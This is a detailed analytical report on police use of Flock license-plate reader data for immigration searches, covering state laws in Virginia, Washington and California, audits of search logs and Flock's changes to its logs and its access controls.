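WHRO, a public broadcaster in Norfolk and home to the Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism, published the first count of immigration searches in Virginia two days after the law took effect, in *Fed's hidden immigration weapon* (2025). Its journalists found about 50 immigration-related searches in the log from Danville, Illinois, that came from the accounts of police and sheriffs in five Virginia counties between June 2024 and April 2025. More than half came from Fairfax County.

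On Flock's website, Virginia departments had posted identical statements that prohibited using the system for immigration enforcement. These were the departments' own policies, so breaking them was not a crime. The journalists asked each department to explain its searches.

| County | Some of the search reasons | The department's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfax | "DHS case assistance," "HSI patrol car arson" | County officers did not run the searches; federal task force officers may have had access |
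| Chesterfield | "ICE fugitive," "HSI tip for money laundering" | Immigration authorities had requested three of the six searches, which concerned a person with several convictions |
| Isle of Wight | "cbp" | An investigator on a CBP task force was working on a narcotics case |
| Loudoun | "HSI 03192025" | The search followed a tip about possible prostitution at a massage parlor |
| Stafford | "Assist DHS" | The sheriff's office was helping the Department of Homeland Security with a criminal case |

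The count of 50 is a poor measure of immigration enforcement. Only Chesterfield confirmed that immigration authorities had asked for searches. Burning a patrol car is plainly a crime, and the other explanations are plausible, though nobody outside the departments has checked them.

Fairfax County shared its system with 13 other agencies, and its spokesperson said the case numbers in the log were not the county's. If federal officers ran the searches, the log listed the wrong agency, as happened with the shared logins in Colorado. One of the searches covered more than 76,000 cameras. The county had removed immigration enforcement from the reasons its own officers could select, but that did not prevent someone from typing "DHS case assistance."

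In September, the same journalists reported a larger count from the logs of Bridgewater, a small town with five Flock cameras, and rural Mecklenburg County. They found nearly 3,000 searches with the words "ICE," "ERO," "immigration" or "deportee," according to WHRO's *Virginia surveillance network tapped thousands of times for immigration cases* (2025). Police in other states ran about nine in ten of these searches, and neither Bridgewater nor Mecklenburg County ran any (WHRO, 2025).

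These searches also came before the law. The logs run from June 1, 2024 to June 21, 2025 and hold 12.7 million entries, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Virginia Data Drop*. Roughly one in every 4,000 entries was therefore an immigration-related search. The two logs probably overlap, so the number of separate searches may be below 3,000.

The Warren County Sheriff's Office ran more of these searches than any other Virginia agency. A captain there confirmed that federal immigration authorities had requested them, and said the office stopped sharing the data after July 1. Warren County had no 287(g) agreement with ICE, while Loudoun, which had one, said its search was for a prostitution case. A list of 287(g) agreements therefore doesn't reliably show which departments look up plates for ICE.

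Some cities cut off access without waiting for the state. Charlottesville's police chief, Michael Kochis, learned that other Virginia departments were working with ICE and closed the city's system to all outside agencies. As a result, his officers can't search other departments' cameras. Richmond cut off federal agencies after finding that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had used the city's system to investigate immigration cases.

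### What officials and journalists have found since

Some Virginia departments kept sharing data after July 1. The Crime Commission reported in January 2026 that 20 of the 159 departments in its survey that used plate readers still let out-of-state police search their data. Only about 70 percent of the state's agencies with plate readers had answered the survey. WHRO's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. 'Why?' isn't always clear* (2026) found in its own analysis that Virginia agencies had shared data with 800 agencies outside the state since the law took effect.

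Dana Schrad, the head of the state's police chiefs' association, said some departments had been unsure whether Flock had switched off out-of-state sharing for them. Their uncertainty might excuse an individual officer, since a crime under the law requires intent, but it is a weak excuse for a department, which could have checked its settings.

The same WHRO analysis covered 200,000 searches by nearly 150 Virginia agencies between July and October 2025. The journalists got the records from Mecklenburg County through MuckRock, despite the new exemption from public-records law. They didn't report a count of immigration searches, and many of the reasons listed for the searches were too vague to classify.

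On the day the law took effect, a driver in Norfolk sped away from police and hit an officer. Norfolk police searched for the car nearly 900 times, giving reasons that included "assault on LEO," "stolen," "NPD" and "123." The investigation was legitimate, but an officer could also enter "123" for a search done as a favor to ICE. In more than 1,800 searches, the reason entered was a variation on "suspicious" or "suspect," and one Northampton County deputy ran over 500 of them. The sheriff conceded that the reasons were too general, but said the deputy mostly worked on drug cases.

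The second survey, which the commission published in November 2026, shows much better compliance. Nearly all the agencies with plate readers answered, and the number that reported each problem fell sharply, Cline reports:

| Problem | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| No written policy | 26 | 6 |
| Data kept longer than 21 days | 33 | 7 |
| Continuous sharing with police in other states | 20 | 4 |

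The improvement is more convincing because more agencies answered the second survey, which would normally turn up more violations. But the agencies reported on themselves, and one that misunderstood its sharing settings could have unknowingly given a wrong answer. The commission's staff could not determine whether agencies fully complied with the law.

The agencies also reported about 20 incidents of unauthorized use, two of which led to criminal charges. All Virginia News instead reports that 20 agencies admitted sharing data illegally since January. More than half of those violations seem to have involved police giving data to federal or out-of-state officers during criminal investigations. Neither account mentions an immigration search among these cases.

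Virginia officers still have the access to search on ICE's behalf. The law lets the state's departments, including those that have signed agreements with ICE, search each other's cameras for permitted purposes. By June 23, 2025, 24 sheriff's offices and other agencies in the state had joined ICE's 287(g) program. If one of their deputies looked up a plate for a deportation case and entered "investigation" as the reason, the deputy would break the law, but the department that owned the cameras would struggle to notice.

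Alexandria's police department dealt with this by cutting off camera access for agencies with ICE agreements, as its chief confirmed in September 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Police chief confirms he cut off camera access*). This precaution is sensible and easy to check, but it would not have excluded Warren County.

### Tougher penalties and an emergency exception

On November 10, 2026, the commission voted to recommend stronger penalties. It proposed decertifying officers who break the sharing rules, which would end their police careers in the state, and fining agencies $5,000 for each record they share illegally. It did not recommend banning plate readers (Virginia Mercury, *Va. crime panel recommends tougher penalties for license plate reader misuse*, 2026). The proposals go to the legislature in January 2027.

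The fine would fill an important gap, because the current law punishes individuals but not departments. A department that carelessly leaves its cameras open to other states has probably committed no crime, however long the access lasts. But lawmakers would need to define "record" carefully. If every photograph that an outside agency can search counts as a record shared, a single wrong setting could lead to a fine larger than a small town's police budget.

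The commission also voted unanimously to let police share data with federal and out-of-state agencies without a court order when someone faces an imminent threat of bodily harm. Bell proposed the exception, citing a shooting at Old Dominion University earlier in the year. A Smithfield police officer had given Flock data to the FBI without a court order, and the local prosecutor declined to bring charges. Bell argued that getting a warrant can take too long, particularly on weekends when judges are unavailable.

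That is a good argument for an exception, since the law should not make it a crime to help catch a gunman. But as Senate Majority Leader Scott Surovell pointed out, it is hard to decide what counts as an emergency. One example given to the commission was human trafficking, and Flock said combating it was also one aim of its pilots with CBP and HSI. Unless the exception includes a clear test of imminent danger, immigration agencies could use it to get data that they cannot legally get now.

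### When a lookup breaks the Keep Washington Working Act

Until Washington passed a plate-reader law in March 2026, its main limit on lookups for ICE was the Keep Washington Working Act of 2019, which does not mention plate readers. The act bars local police from signing 287(g) agreements. It also forbids them to give federal immigration authorities nonpublic personal information in a "noncriminal matter," unless state or federal law requires it.

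The log shows that someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran the two "ICE" searches and connected them with ICE. UWCHR may well be right that the office broke the act with these searches, but to prove a violation, the state would also have to establish that the office gave ICE personal information and that the case was not criminal.

The act's information rule covers only "providing" information, which is narrower than helping in general. An officer who runs a plate for ICE and finds nothing may have provided no information. Police could also argue that a plate reader records cars, not people. That argument is weak when an ICE agent already knows who drives the car, because the agent then learns from the sighting where that person has been.

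An officer who gives ICE a driver's location breaks this rule whether or not ICE asked for it. An agent's request does not make the disclosure legal, because local police are not obliged to answer it. The request is useful evidence, however, because it can establish who received the information and why they wanted it.

Most disputes would probably depend on whether the matter was criminal. The rule allows local police to share what they find with HSI in a child abuse investigation, and to help prosecute someone for illegal re-entry, which is a federal crime. Deportation is a civil process, even for someone with a long criminal record. A department in Washington therefore could not justify a search as Chesterfield County did, by saying it concerned a "criminal alien" with several convictions, unless ICE was also pursuing a criminal case.

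The act is much harder to apply to the departments whose cameras an officer searches. A police department that opened its data to Yakima County gave it to a sheriff, not to ICE. Similarly, a department that shared with police in Texas did not share with a federal immigration authority, even if a Texas deputy then searched its cameras on ICE's behalf. The act has no limit on out-of-state sharing like Virginia's, so it did not restrict most sharing through National Lookup.

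The case for a violation is stronger where a department shared data directly with Border Patrol, which is clearly a federal immigration authority. Such a department gave Border Patrol continuous access without deciding on each search, and some agents typed "immigration" as the reason. These facts weaken the defense that the department meant to help only with criminal cases, such as drug trafficking. Departments that never knowingly gave Border Patrol access have a better defense, since it is hard to say that they provided anything.

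A law of this kind would make some of the New York searches easier to challenge, because an officer who typed "Immigration (civil/administrative)" as the reason could hardly claim later that the case was criminal.

It makes sense to treat such a lookup as prohibited cooperation even if the law does not mention cameras. An officer who tells ICE where someone parks each night has helped with the arrest, whether the officer learned it from a plate reader or by watching the street. Police can fairly respond that the reason entered for a search does not prove they told ICE anything. That defense is stronger under a law like Washington's, which restricts what police disclose, than under one like California's, which also forbids them to spend staff time on the search.

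## What search logs and audits reveal and miss

Audits of Flock's search logs are good at finding agencies that should never have had access to a department's cameras. They are much worse at finding searches that an officer with legitimate access ran as a favor to ICE, because the only clue is usually the reason the officer entered for the search.

### How an audit works

A police department can download its own search logs from Flock as a spreadsheet, 31 days at a time, but outside auditors have to file a public records request, according to Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs*. Flock has advised departments to consider blacking out plates, search reasons and case numbers before releasing the logs.

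Tiburon, a small town north of San Francisco, at first blacked out the reason for every search in its log, as El Cajon did. The log listed 576,000 searches that outside agencies ran between May and August 2025. The town released most of the reasons after the local newspaper, The Ark, objected, according to the paper's *Ark investigation uncovers federal searches of Tiburon license-plate data*.

The auditor then picks out suspicious searches, either by the searching agency's name or by words such as "ICE" in the search reason, and checks each one against the law. The agency's name is often enough to identify a violation if the law bans sharing with certain agencies, but not if it bans sharing for certain purposes.

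In a log from Ventura County, California, searches by out-of-state agencies far outnumbered those with a stated immigration purpose. The Ventura County Sheriff's Office had turned off Flock's National Lookup in June 2023 to comply with state law. In February 2026, it found that a Flock error had still let agencies outside California search its data from February 19 to March 19, 2025. Those agencies ran just over 364,000 searches, and in 299 of them, or 0.08 percent, the stated reason referred to immigration enforcement. Flock Safety's *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* (2026) acknowledges that the county's cameras were "inadvertently accessible" to police in other states.

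California bans sharing license-plate reader data with certain recipients, so all 364,000 searches are a problem. If Ventura County had only a ban on sharing for certain purposes, the auditor would have 299 suspicious searches and no easy way to tell how many of the rest were also for ICE.

A list of sharing partners can expose a mistake even when hardly anyone has used the access. *New California Report, Old Flock Shenanigans*, from the website Have I Been Flocked?, found that police in Seaside, California, were sharing data with police in Goshen, a village of fewer than 6,000 people that is the seat of Orange County, New York. The site's best guess is that Seaside meant to share with Orange County, California.

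The name in the log can also be wrong for reasons other than shared logins. A Washington Post investigation that Miller quotes found that a former officer in Georgia searched Flock more than 60 times in the five years after leaving the force. The Post also found at least 11 cases in which officials had discovered unauthorized users in Flock databases.

More often, an agency with permission to search does so for someone else, as happened in Tiburon. So the auditor has to read the search reasons even when a ban is based on who receives the data.

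### Tiburon

The Ark audited Tiburon's log twice. For May to August 2025, it found 475 searches in which nine California agencies cited federal bodies. Citrus Heights police made 413 of these for postal investigations. Tiburon's police chief, Michelle Jean, then audited July to December and said in February 2026 that 23 agencies had made potentially illegal searches. In March, The Ark published its own audit of the same six months, with a much larger result.

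| Count, July to December 2025 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.22 million | Searches of Tiburon's data by outside agencies |
| 16,029 | Searches that The Ark flagged because of apparent links to federal or out-of-state agencies, including task forces with federal agents |
| About 500 | Searches that the police's keywords would have found, by The Ark's estimate |
| 41 | California agencies that ran the 16,029 searches |
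| 23 | Agencies that the police said they had identified |

The police looked for mentions of ICE, CBP, HSI, the Postal Service, the Department of Agriculture, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Marshals Service, "U.S. Park Services," Interpol and the word "federal." Their list left out the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security itself and two groups that include federal agents: Riverside County's Special Investigations Bureau and the High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas program.

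The Ark counted 16,029 flagged searches in six months of the log and estimated that the keywords would have caught 500 of them, or about 3.1 percent. The flagged searches made up 1.3 percent of all outside searches.

The estimate that the police could find 3 percent of the flagged searches may be a little low. The Orange County sheriff ran 4,771 of those searches, citing CBP, HSI or HIDTA. HIDTA accounted for at most 4,220 of them, so at least 551 should have cited CBP or HSI, which were both on the police's list. Citrus Heights also cited the Postal Service 159 times, and Santa Clara police cited the DEA and the Marshals Service 103 times. Unless officers wrote these names in a form the keywords didn't match, the police should have been able to find at least 800 searches, or about 5 percent, which is still a small share.

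This percentage measures only the police's keywords, because the police never disclosed how many searches their audit found. The audit may have done worse than the keywords, since it missed 22 of the 41 agencies, and 18 of those 22 had typed terms on the police's own list.

The two lists differ in both directions, since The Ark could not confirm five of the agencies that the police had flagged. The difference of 18 between the two counts, 41 and 23, is therefore not the number of agencies the police missed.

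The 97 percent makes the police look worse than they were in one respect, because the sheriffs of Riverside and Orange counties ran 15,478 of the 16,029 searches. Tiburon later cut off both. An auditor can identify the agency behind most improper searches without finding every one.

The larger count also relies on a broad definition of a suspicious search. Many of the searches it includes come from drug and other task forces in which local officers work alongside federal agents. A search by such a task force breaks SB 34 only if a federal agent receives the result, and the log doesn't show whether one did. Jean made this point about a Tiburon officer's own searches that mentioned the Postal Service, which were for a vehicle involved in mail theft. Mill Valley's police chief, Rick Navarro, argued that California officers on these teams can use plate data without sharing it with their federal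 partners.

Nick Hidalgo, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, replied that the law bars any sharing with federal officers, including those embedded in local teams. Hidalgo is probably right about the law, and members of a joint task force probably don't routinely keep a suspect's location from each other. But The Ark was right to call the searches "potentially" illegal. HIDTA investigates drug trafficking, and The Ark did not say how many of the 16,029 searches concerned immigration.

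Tiburon's new policy, adopted in December 2025, requires a monthly check of at least five randomly chosen outside searches, out of more than 200,000. If 1.3 percent of the searches are suspicious, a sample of five would include at least one suspicious search in roughly one month out of 16, and the person checking would still have to recognize it.

An audit also needs to have consequences. Jean wrote to 21 agencies on January 15 and gave them 30 days to explain their searches. Four days after the deadline, Tiburon had no record of a reply from any of them. By March 23 it had revoked 10 agencies' access, but its list of sharing partners had grown from 132 to 199 since July.

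Neighboring towns had better results when they shared data with fewer agencies. The Ark found 1,013 searches with federal links in Mill Valley's log for October 2025. The city restricted outside access in November, and The Ark found no apparent violations in November or December. In Belvedere, 15 agencies had run 3,150 searches with federal links in three months. The city now shares data only with agencies in Marin County.

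### San Francisco

In May 2026 a routine audit by San Francisco's police found that the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC) had been searching the city's plate data for agencies that were not allowed to have it. NCRIC passes information between local, state and federal agencies, and it had permission to search because it is a California agency. The police counted 299 improper searches over about a year, or 0.005 percent of all searches in that time, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Flock Safety denies that feds directly accessed San Francisco's camera system* (2026). That percentage implies about six million searches in total.

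According to police chief Derrick Lew's description of the audit (San Francisco Police Commission, 2026), log entries for NCRIC's searches referred to federal agencies, so the police cut off its access and reviewed all its searches of the city's data. NCRIC then traced the improper searches to analysts at the Western States Information Network, a federally funded group that supports police across the West. The group said its analysts had not known that California law prohibited the sharing.

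Mission Local (2026) reports that the searches were made for the DEA, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US Marshals, the US Forest Service and the state police of Idaho and Oregon, among others. The stated reasons ranged from homicide and kidnapping to theft and poaching. Under SB 34, the police could call the searches improper without deciding whether the reasons were good.

The police said the audit "did not find any inquiries referencing immigration enforcement," and that the agencies it identified did not include ICE or the Department of Homeland Security. These findings do not rule out that data reached ICE. Lew acknowledged to the commission that the police did not know which searches had found a vehicle or what the analysts had passed on, according to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026). Mission Local adds that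 one federal agency can give data to another. In 2025, for example, the IRS sent ICE the addresses of some 47,000 people.

Flock's spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, presented the case as a success for the company's logs, saying "This is how accountability is designed to work," according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. Lewbel has a point, since the police could not have found the searches without a log. But they found them only after about a year, and they were lucky that the analysts had named the agencies they were helping. Analysts deliberately evading the law would have left those names out.

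Each search also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies, any of which could have spotted it. San Francisco's police said they were the first to discover the problem. But The Ark had reported in March that NCRIC had searched Belvedere's data for "Spokane DEA, drugs," which appears to be the same kind of search on behalf of a federal office in another state.

San Francisco's rate of 0.005 percent is far below Tiburon's 1.3 percent, but most of the gap probably comes from what each audit counted. The San Francisco figure covers searches that one center ran for outside agencies, while The Ark also counted searches by California officers on joint task forces. In an earlier and far larger failure, out-of-state agencies searched San Francisco's data directly 1.6 million times in 2024 and 2025. Those searches were much easier to detect because the agencies' names alone would have shown that they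 were from out of state.

### Hidden searches and false alarms

A keyword audit misses an immigration search if the officer gave a vague or false reason for it. A security analyst who studied the log from Santa Cruz, California, estimated that about a quarter of the search reasons were too general to mean anything, according to Santa Cruz Local's *Dozens of California agencies shared license plate data with feds* (2025). The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (2025) reports that some agencies in the log from Riverside County, California, gave vague reasons for most of their searches. Officers who searched the data of the village of Riverside, Illinois, gave reasons such as "LMAO," Miller reports.

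Some of the vagueness in search logs is deliberate. An intelligence center in the Houston area told police to be "as vague as permissible" about why they use Flock, according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’*. The center said it feared that people might use published logs to retaliate against officers. If police follow this advice, an audit of the reasons for their searches is nearly useless.

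Keywords also produce false alarms. Santa Cruz's log for June 2024 to October 2025 shows that 32 California agencies ran nearly 4,000 searches with terms such as "ICE," "HSI" or "CBP." Some appeared to concern drug trafficking, and the city's police chief, Bernie Escalante, said some may have been legal.

The reasons officers enter for searches vary in how clearly they show the purpose. The Barbed Wire (2025) found that entries by the Texas Department of Public Safety in 2025 included "ICE Operation" and "ICE Support." Houston police ran 109 immigration-related searches that year, and for all but three they entered only the word "immigration." Government Technology reports that it isn't clear what the Houston searches were for. In reply to criticism, Flock's chief executive wrote that agencies should set their own rules for how officers fill in the reason field.

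The two kinds of error don't cancel out, because an auditor can investigate a false alarm by asking the department for the case file but has no reason to ask about a search that looks routine.

It is hard to tell from the logs whether public attention has reduced immigration searches. Santa Cruz Local found few searches with immigration-related terms after July 2025, soon after reporters exposed the practice in California. But many of the same agencies later ran hundreds of searches with no case number and no reason beyond "investigation," so they may have stopped helping federal agents or only stopped mentioning it.

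Case numbers would help, because an auditor could compare each search with a police report. The Ark made a similar check in Tiburon using public records. At about 3 a.m. on February 11, 2026, a sergeant ran 12 searches in half an hour and gave vehicle theft as the reason, but the records showed no stolen vehicles in Tiburon or Belvedere in the previous 10 months. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a car stolen in another town, but a case number would have settled the question quickly. San José decided in March 2026 to require one for each search, according to the news site Local News Matters. Flock's own case-number requirement will exempt emergency searches, but the system will flag them for review, Rankin and Lauer report.

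### What Flock removed from the logs

In October 2025, while auditors were asking for more detail, Flock let agencies remove the search reason from the search records on their public web pages. Flock's Josh Thomas explained in a company post that officers sometimes typed sensitive details of active investigations in the reason field (Thomas (2025), in *Policy Pulse*). Flock also announced that officers would have to choose an offense type, such as burglary, from a menu before each search.

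A larger change came in December and affected the logs that police themselves use to check on outsiders. Colwell (2025), in *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures*, an email from a Flock executive to police customers, listed what these logs would no longer contain:

- the officer's name
- the plate
- the description of the vehicle
- the reason in the officer's own words

The searching agency, the date, the offense type and a unique identifier for the search would remain.

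Flock said it wanted to protect officers and active investigations, and it had some cause for concern. Several police departments had released logs without blacking out the plates, and a website had put more than 2.3 million of those plates into a searchable database, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. A suspect could have used it to find out that police were looking for their car. One careless department could also expose the investigations of thousands of other departments, because its log includes their searches.

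But the harm came from publishing the logs, and Flock removed the details from the police's own copies too. The change also contradicts an earlier promise. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) quotes Langley writing in June 2025 that every search and its reason would be "preserved permanently" in the audit trail of each agency whose cameras were searched. Van Pelt runs the website with the searchable database and is hardly neutral, but the quotation accurately shows what Flock had told its customers.

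Flock may not have made every change it announced. The Ark confirmed in March that officer names and plates no longer appeared in Tiburon's log, but described the free-text reason as an optional addition to the menu. The guide to requesting logs still lists the reason as a field. San Francisco's audit in May also relied on references to outside agencies.

The menu can obscure the reason for a search even if the free-text field remains, because many officers no longer fill that field in. The menu and Flock's automatic blocking of certain keywords can make a log look cleaner even if officers haven't changed what they do. Someone who looks up a plate for ICE can select "Larceny/Theft Offenses," and the entry will look like any other theft case. Dave Maass of EFF saw some value in the menu, since about one in ten searches had previously given only "investigation" as the reason. But he doubted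 that officers would be as candid now that they know the public reads the logs.

A department that wants to know who ran a suspicious search must now quote the identifier to the searching agency, which may be the one that broke the rules. Tiburon would have to make about 2,000 calls a month to check just 1 percent of outside searches this way.

*The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*, from the site Have I Been Flocked?, argues that entries in search logs can go missing from one download to the next without any error message. If this is right, an auditor could search a log correctly and still miss a violation. The site offers only a possible explanation for the missing entries.

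### Whether the shorter logs break California law

EFF and the ACLU say that the December change puts Flock's California customers in breach of SB 34. The law's record-keeping rule applies to anyone who operates plate readers and "accesses or provides access to" the data. Under the California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 1798.90.52*, the operator must keep a record of each access with at least:

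- the date and time
- the plate or other details used in the search
- the username of the person who searched, and that person's organization
- the purpose

The logs that Tiburon now gets on outside searches lack the plate and the username. Maass told The Ark that removing them is "just against the law." Maass and Hidalgo also say that a menu choice such as "burglary" is too general to count as the purpose. The attorney general's 2024 model policy partly supports them because it asks for specific details such as a case number.

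Flock does not appear to have answered this claim directly, and The Ark could not reach the company for comment. In a February 2026 email to California police, published by the city of Palo Alto, Flock Safety (2026) wrote that each instance of sharing is "fully visible at all times" through its software and logs. These show that a search took place, but not the plate or the officer. The company also said the menu makes audit reports clearer. In September, Flock Safety's *California SB34* (2026), a guide for businesses, described the duty as recording certain information, "including" the date, time and purpose. It did not mention the plate or the username, but such a summary is weak evidence of how Flock interprets the law.

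Flock's best defense is probably that the full record still exists. The searching agency's log contains the officer's name and the plate, and the identifier connects the two entries. The law requires an operator to "maintain" a record but does not require it to appear in a monthly download. If Flock stores the complete record for Tiburon and provides it on request, the town may well be complying with the law.

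The critics can answer that the duty falls on the operator that provides access, which they take to be Tiburon. A town can hardly claim to maintain a record that another police department controls and won't let it see. The critics have the better argument unless Flock gives its customers a way to get the missing details without asking the agency they are checking on.

The dispute also complicates Flock's defense in court. A class action filed in San Francisco in February 2026 claims that Flock is itself an operator under SB 34 and shares responsibility for illegal access. Flock insists that only its customers are operators, which makes it harder to explain why those customers can't see the records the law requires operators to keep.

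## What Flock changed in its system, and where the controls failed

Flock has introduced its newer controls in stages since March 2025. They are fairly good at limiting who can search a department's cameras, provided the settings work as the company describes. They are much weaker at restricting the purpose of a search, because the software relies solely on what the officer enters.

| Control | What triggers it | What it blocks | Who controls it | State rule it serves |
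|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from National Lookup | Nothing; it always applies | Nationwide searches of cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia | Flock | Limits on out-of-state recipients |
| Search-word filter | An immigration or abortion term in the search reason | Data from protected cameras | Flock in some states; elsewhere, each department can turn it on | Bans by purpose |
| Offense menu | Every search | Searches with no offense type | Flock | Duties to record the purpose |
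| Offense filter for sharing | The offense type an outside officer selects | Searches for offenses the camera's owner has not allowed | The department that owns the data | Bans by purpose |
| Case code | Every search | Searches without a code, except in emergencies | Each department at first; Flock by the end of 2026 | Virginia's case-number rule |
| Federal label | A federal agency's own account | Automatic access through statewide or nationwide lookup | Flock, though departments can still approve direct sharing where the law allows | Bans on federal recipients |
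| Misuse alerts and lockout | Unusual search activity | The user's access, until an administrator reviews it | Each department at first; Flock by the end of 2026 | Duties to audit searches and protect data |

### Removing three states from National Lookup

In June 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool* reported that agencies around the country could no longer search cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia. The story linked the change to its own reporting on searches for ICE and to Virginia's new law. That explanation does not fit California, where Flock Safety told police that it had disabled the feature in March 2025, two months before the first story about ICE. El Cajon's log shows out-of-state searches dropping sharply in April.

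The removal did not affect direct sharing, which is a separate setting. In June 2025, Flock blocked out-of-state agencies from setting up new direct sharing with California departments. It also revoked the remaining arrangements, but only "with customer consent." El Cajon presumably refused, since it still listed more than 100 out-of-state agencies the following January. Flock could have ended that sharing anyway, but it would have been siding with the Attorney General against its own customer.

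Flock says California departments can no longer share data with out-of-state or federal agencies, even by mistake, and that Flock cannot enable such sharing either. Since Flock writes the software and could change it, "cannot" presumably means that no employee can enable sharing by changing a setting.

Direct sharing continued in the other two states. Flock's nearest equivalent to Illinois's written declaration is a step in which outside agencies affirm that they comply with state law. That step is easy to automate, but all 47 agencies that Flock cut off from Illinois data had completed it.

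Searches within a state also continued. *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE* (Richards, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Flock by five California drivers, who allege that in April 2025 the California Highway Patrol searched 845 California agencies' databases on ICE's behalf. A limit on out-of-state access could not have stopped such a search.

### Filters on immigration and abortion terms

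Flock launched its search-word filter in Illinois on June 12, 2025. If an officer's search reason includes a term that suggests a purpose Illinois forbids, the software leaves Illinois cameras out of the search. The officer can still get results from other states.

Oregon got the filter on July 25, although it had no statewide policy on plate readers. Senator Ron Wyden's staff had asked Flock to copy the Illinois filter, according to his office's *Wyden Announces Agreement by License Plate Surveillance Tech Company* (2025). California also got its filter in July. By February 2026, Flock applied the immigration filter in eight states. It listed eight other states and Washington, D.C., as places where it filters only searches about reproductive care. Departments elsewhere can turn on either filter, even in states with no plate-reader law.

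The filter's obvious weakness is that it checks words. Critics in Oregon pointed this out as soon as Wyden announced the deal, while local police praised the deal, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *Flock Safety to filter out immigration, abortion-related searches of Oregon license plates* (2025). ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) says officers quickly realized the system would accept "investigation" or even "hehehe" as a reason.

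The filter can also block legal searches. Illinois allows its police to help HSI catch a retail thief, but an officer who mentions ICE in the search reason could lose the Illinois results. The officer can get them back by entering a vaguer reason, so the filter gives officers an incentive to be less candid, which makes the search logs less useful to auditors.

Wyden gave up on the filter within three months. In October 2025 he wrote that Flock could not keep its commitment to Oregonians, and he advised communities to reconsider their cameras. He called abuses "not only likely but inevitable" and said Flock was "unable and uninterested in preventing them," as quoted by Cox. It is fair to say Flock was unable to prevent searches that gave a false reason, but "uninterested" is harder to defend, since Flock had by then cut off 47 agencies and built several controls, though mostly after others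 had exposed the problem.

According to Hansen-White (2025), Dan Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, replied that credible allegations of abuse were statistically negligible across 6,000 communities. That may be true of the known cases, but an ICE search will rarely be detected if the officer enters "investigation" as the reason.

### Offense types, case codes and misuse alerts

Flock also responded to vague search reasons with the offense menu, which became mandatory in California in December 2025. Its categories come from the FBI's system for reporting crime statistics. In August 2026 Flock announced a way for departments to use those categories to limit searches by outsiders. *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) gives the example of a city that lets a neighboring agency search its cameras only for stolen vehicles, missing people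 or violent crime.

The ACLU objects that the new filter, which requires officers to select an offense, is a new version of the same idea, since an officer can pick an acceptable offense whether or not it is accurate. That is right, but an officer who wants to help ICE now has to select a false offense, where before they could enter a vague reason like "investigation". A false entry is easier to punish than a vague one if anyone finds it.

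Case codes could help someone find an immigration search. Rankin and Lauer report that the codes will come from each department's records system. Flock first offered them as an option in July 2025, the month Virginia's case-number rule took effect. The ACLU groups case codes with the search reasons that officers already evade. That seems too harsh, because a code refers to a file outside Flock. But when an outside agency searches a department's cameras, that department usually can't open the file. An immigration search could also carry a valid code if ICE asks about someone who has a local case.

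In June 2025 Flock also promised to release an automated tool by the end of that year that would alert administrators to suspicious searches. Langley says Audit Assistance, which appears to be the same tool, launched 16 weeks before the August 2026 announcement, in late April. More than a third of customers had adopted it by August. Flock will require it for all police customers by the end of 2026, and will also automatically suspend users whose activity meets its definition of abnormal.

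Langley says the tool's alerts have been linked to the arrests of several officers. The ACLU replies that nobody outside Flock has evaluated it, so it might catch 95 percent of violators or 5 percent. The tool is probably better at catching officers who stalk someone than those who help ICE, because checking a former partner's car every night creates an odd pattern, while a single lookup for a federal agent can look like any other search.

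An alert is useful only if someone acts on it, and Security Management, a trade magazine, points out that many of the August changes will work only if customers enforce them. In most immigration cases, that customer is the department whose officer ran the search.

### Federal labels, state settings and contracts

The "Federal" label that Langley promised after the Border Patrol pilot suits California's law, which bans sharing based on who receives the data, because an administrator can now see that an agency asking for access is federal. The label should also help in Illinois, where it is unclear whether the statute covers federal agencies.

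The label works only if the federal agent uses a federal account. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers call for FTC probe into Flock Safety* reports that Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi complained to the Federal Trade Commission that numerous federal agents had used other people's passwords to get into Flock without anyone detecting or blocking them. In August 2026, Flock began requiring multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. That should stop most people who have only a password, but it won't stop a federal agent if a local officer also shares the login code.

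Flock also adjusts its product to each state's law by limiting how long departments can keep data, restricting sharing, and supporting required audit records. Software can enforce the time limit very reliably, because it can delete data on a set date without relying on anyone to be honest.

Contracts can restrict Flock itself. If Flock broke the Connecticut clause that Braga describes, or the promise that Virginia requires of vendors, the customer could sue or cancel. But nobody can learn from a contract between Flock and a police department why an officer in another department ran a search, or what that officer told ICE afterwards.

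### Mountain View: settings the police say they never chose

Mountain View, in Silicon Valley, switched on its first Flock camera on August 14, 2024. City policy required the police chief or a designee to approve each agency before it could search the data. Two settings allowed searches without that approval, according to the city's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026).

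The first was nationwide search. The city says Flock turned it on for that one camera without the police's permission or knowledge, and that it stayed on until November 2024. Several federal agencies used it, but ICE did not, according to KTVU's *Mountain View turns off license plate readers because of 'unauthorized' federal use*. The city could not find out whether the searches had returned any plate data, because Flock had not kept the records.

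The second setting, statewide search, exposed far more data. It covered 29 of the city's 30 cameras and stayed on until January 5, 2026. The city had approved about 75 California agencies. More than 250 unapproved agencies ran roughly 600,000 searches between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026).

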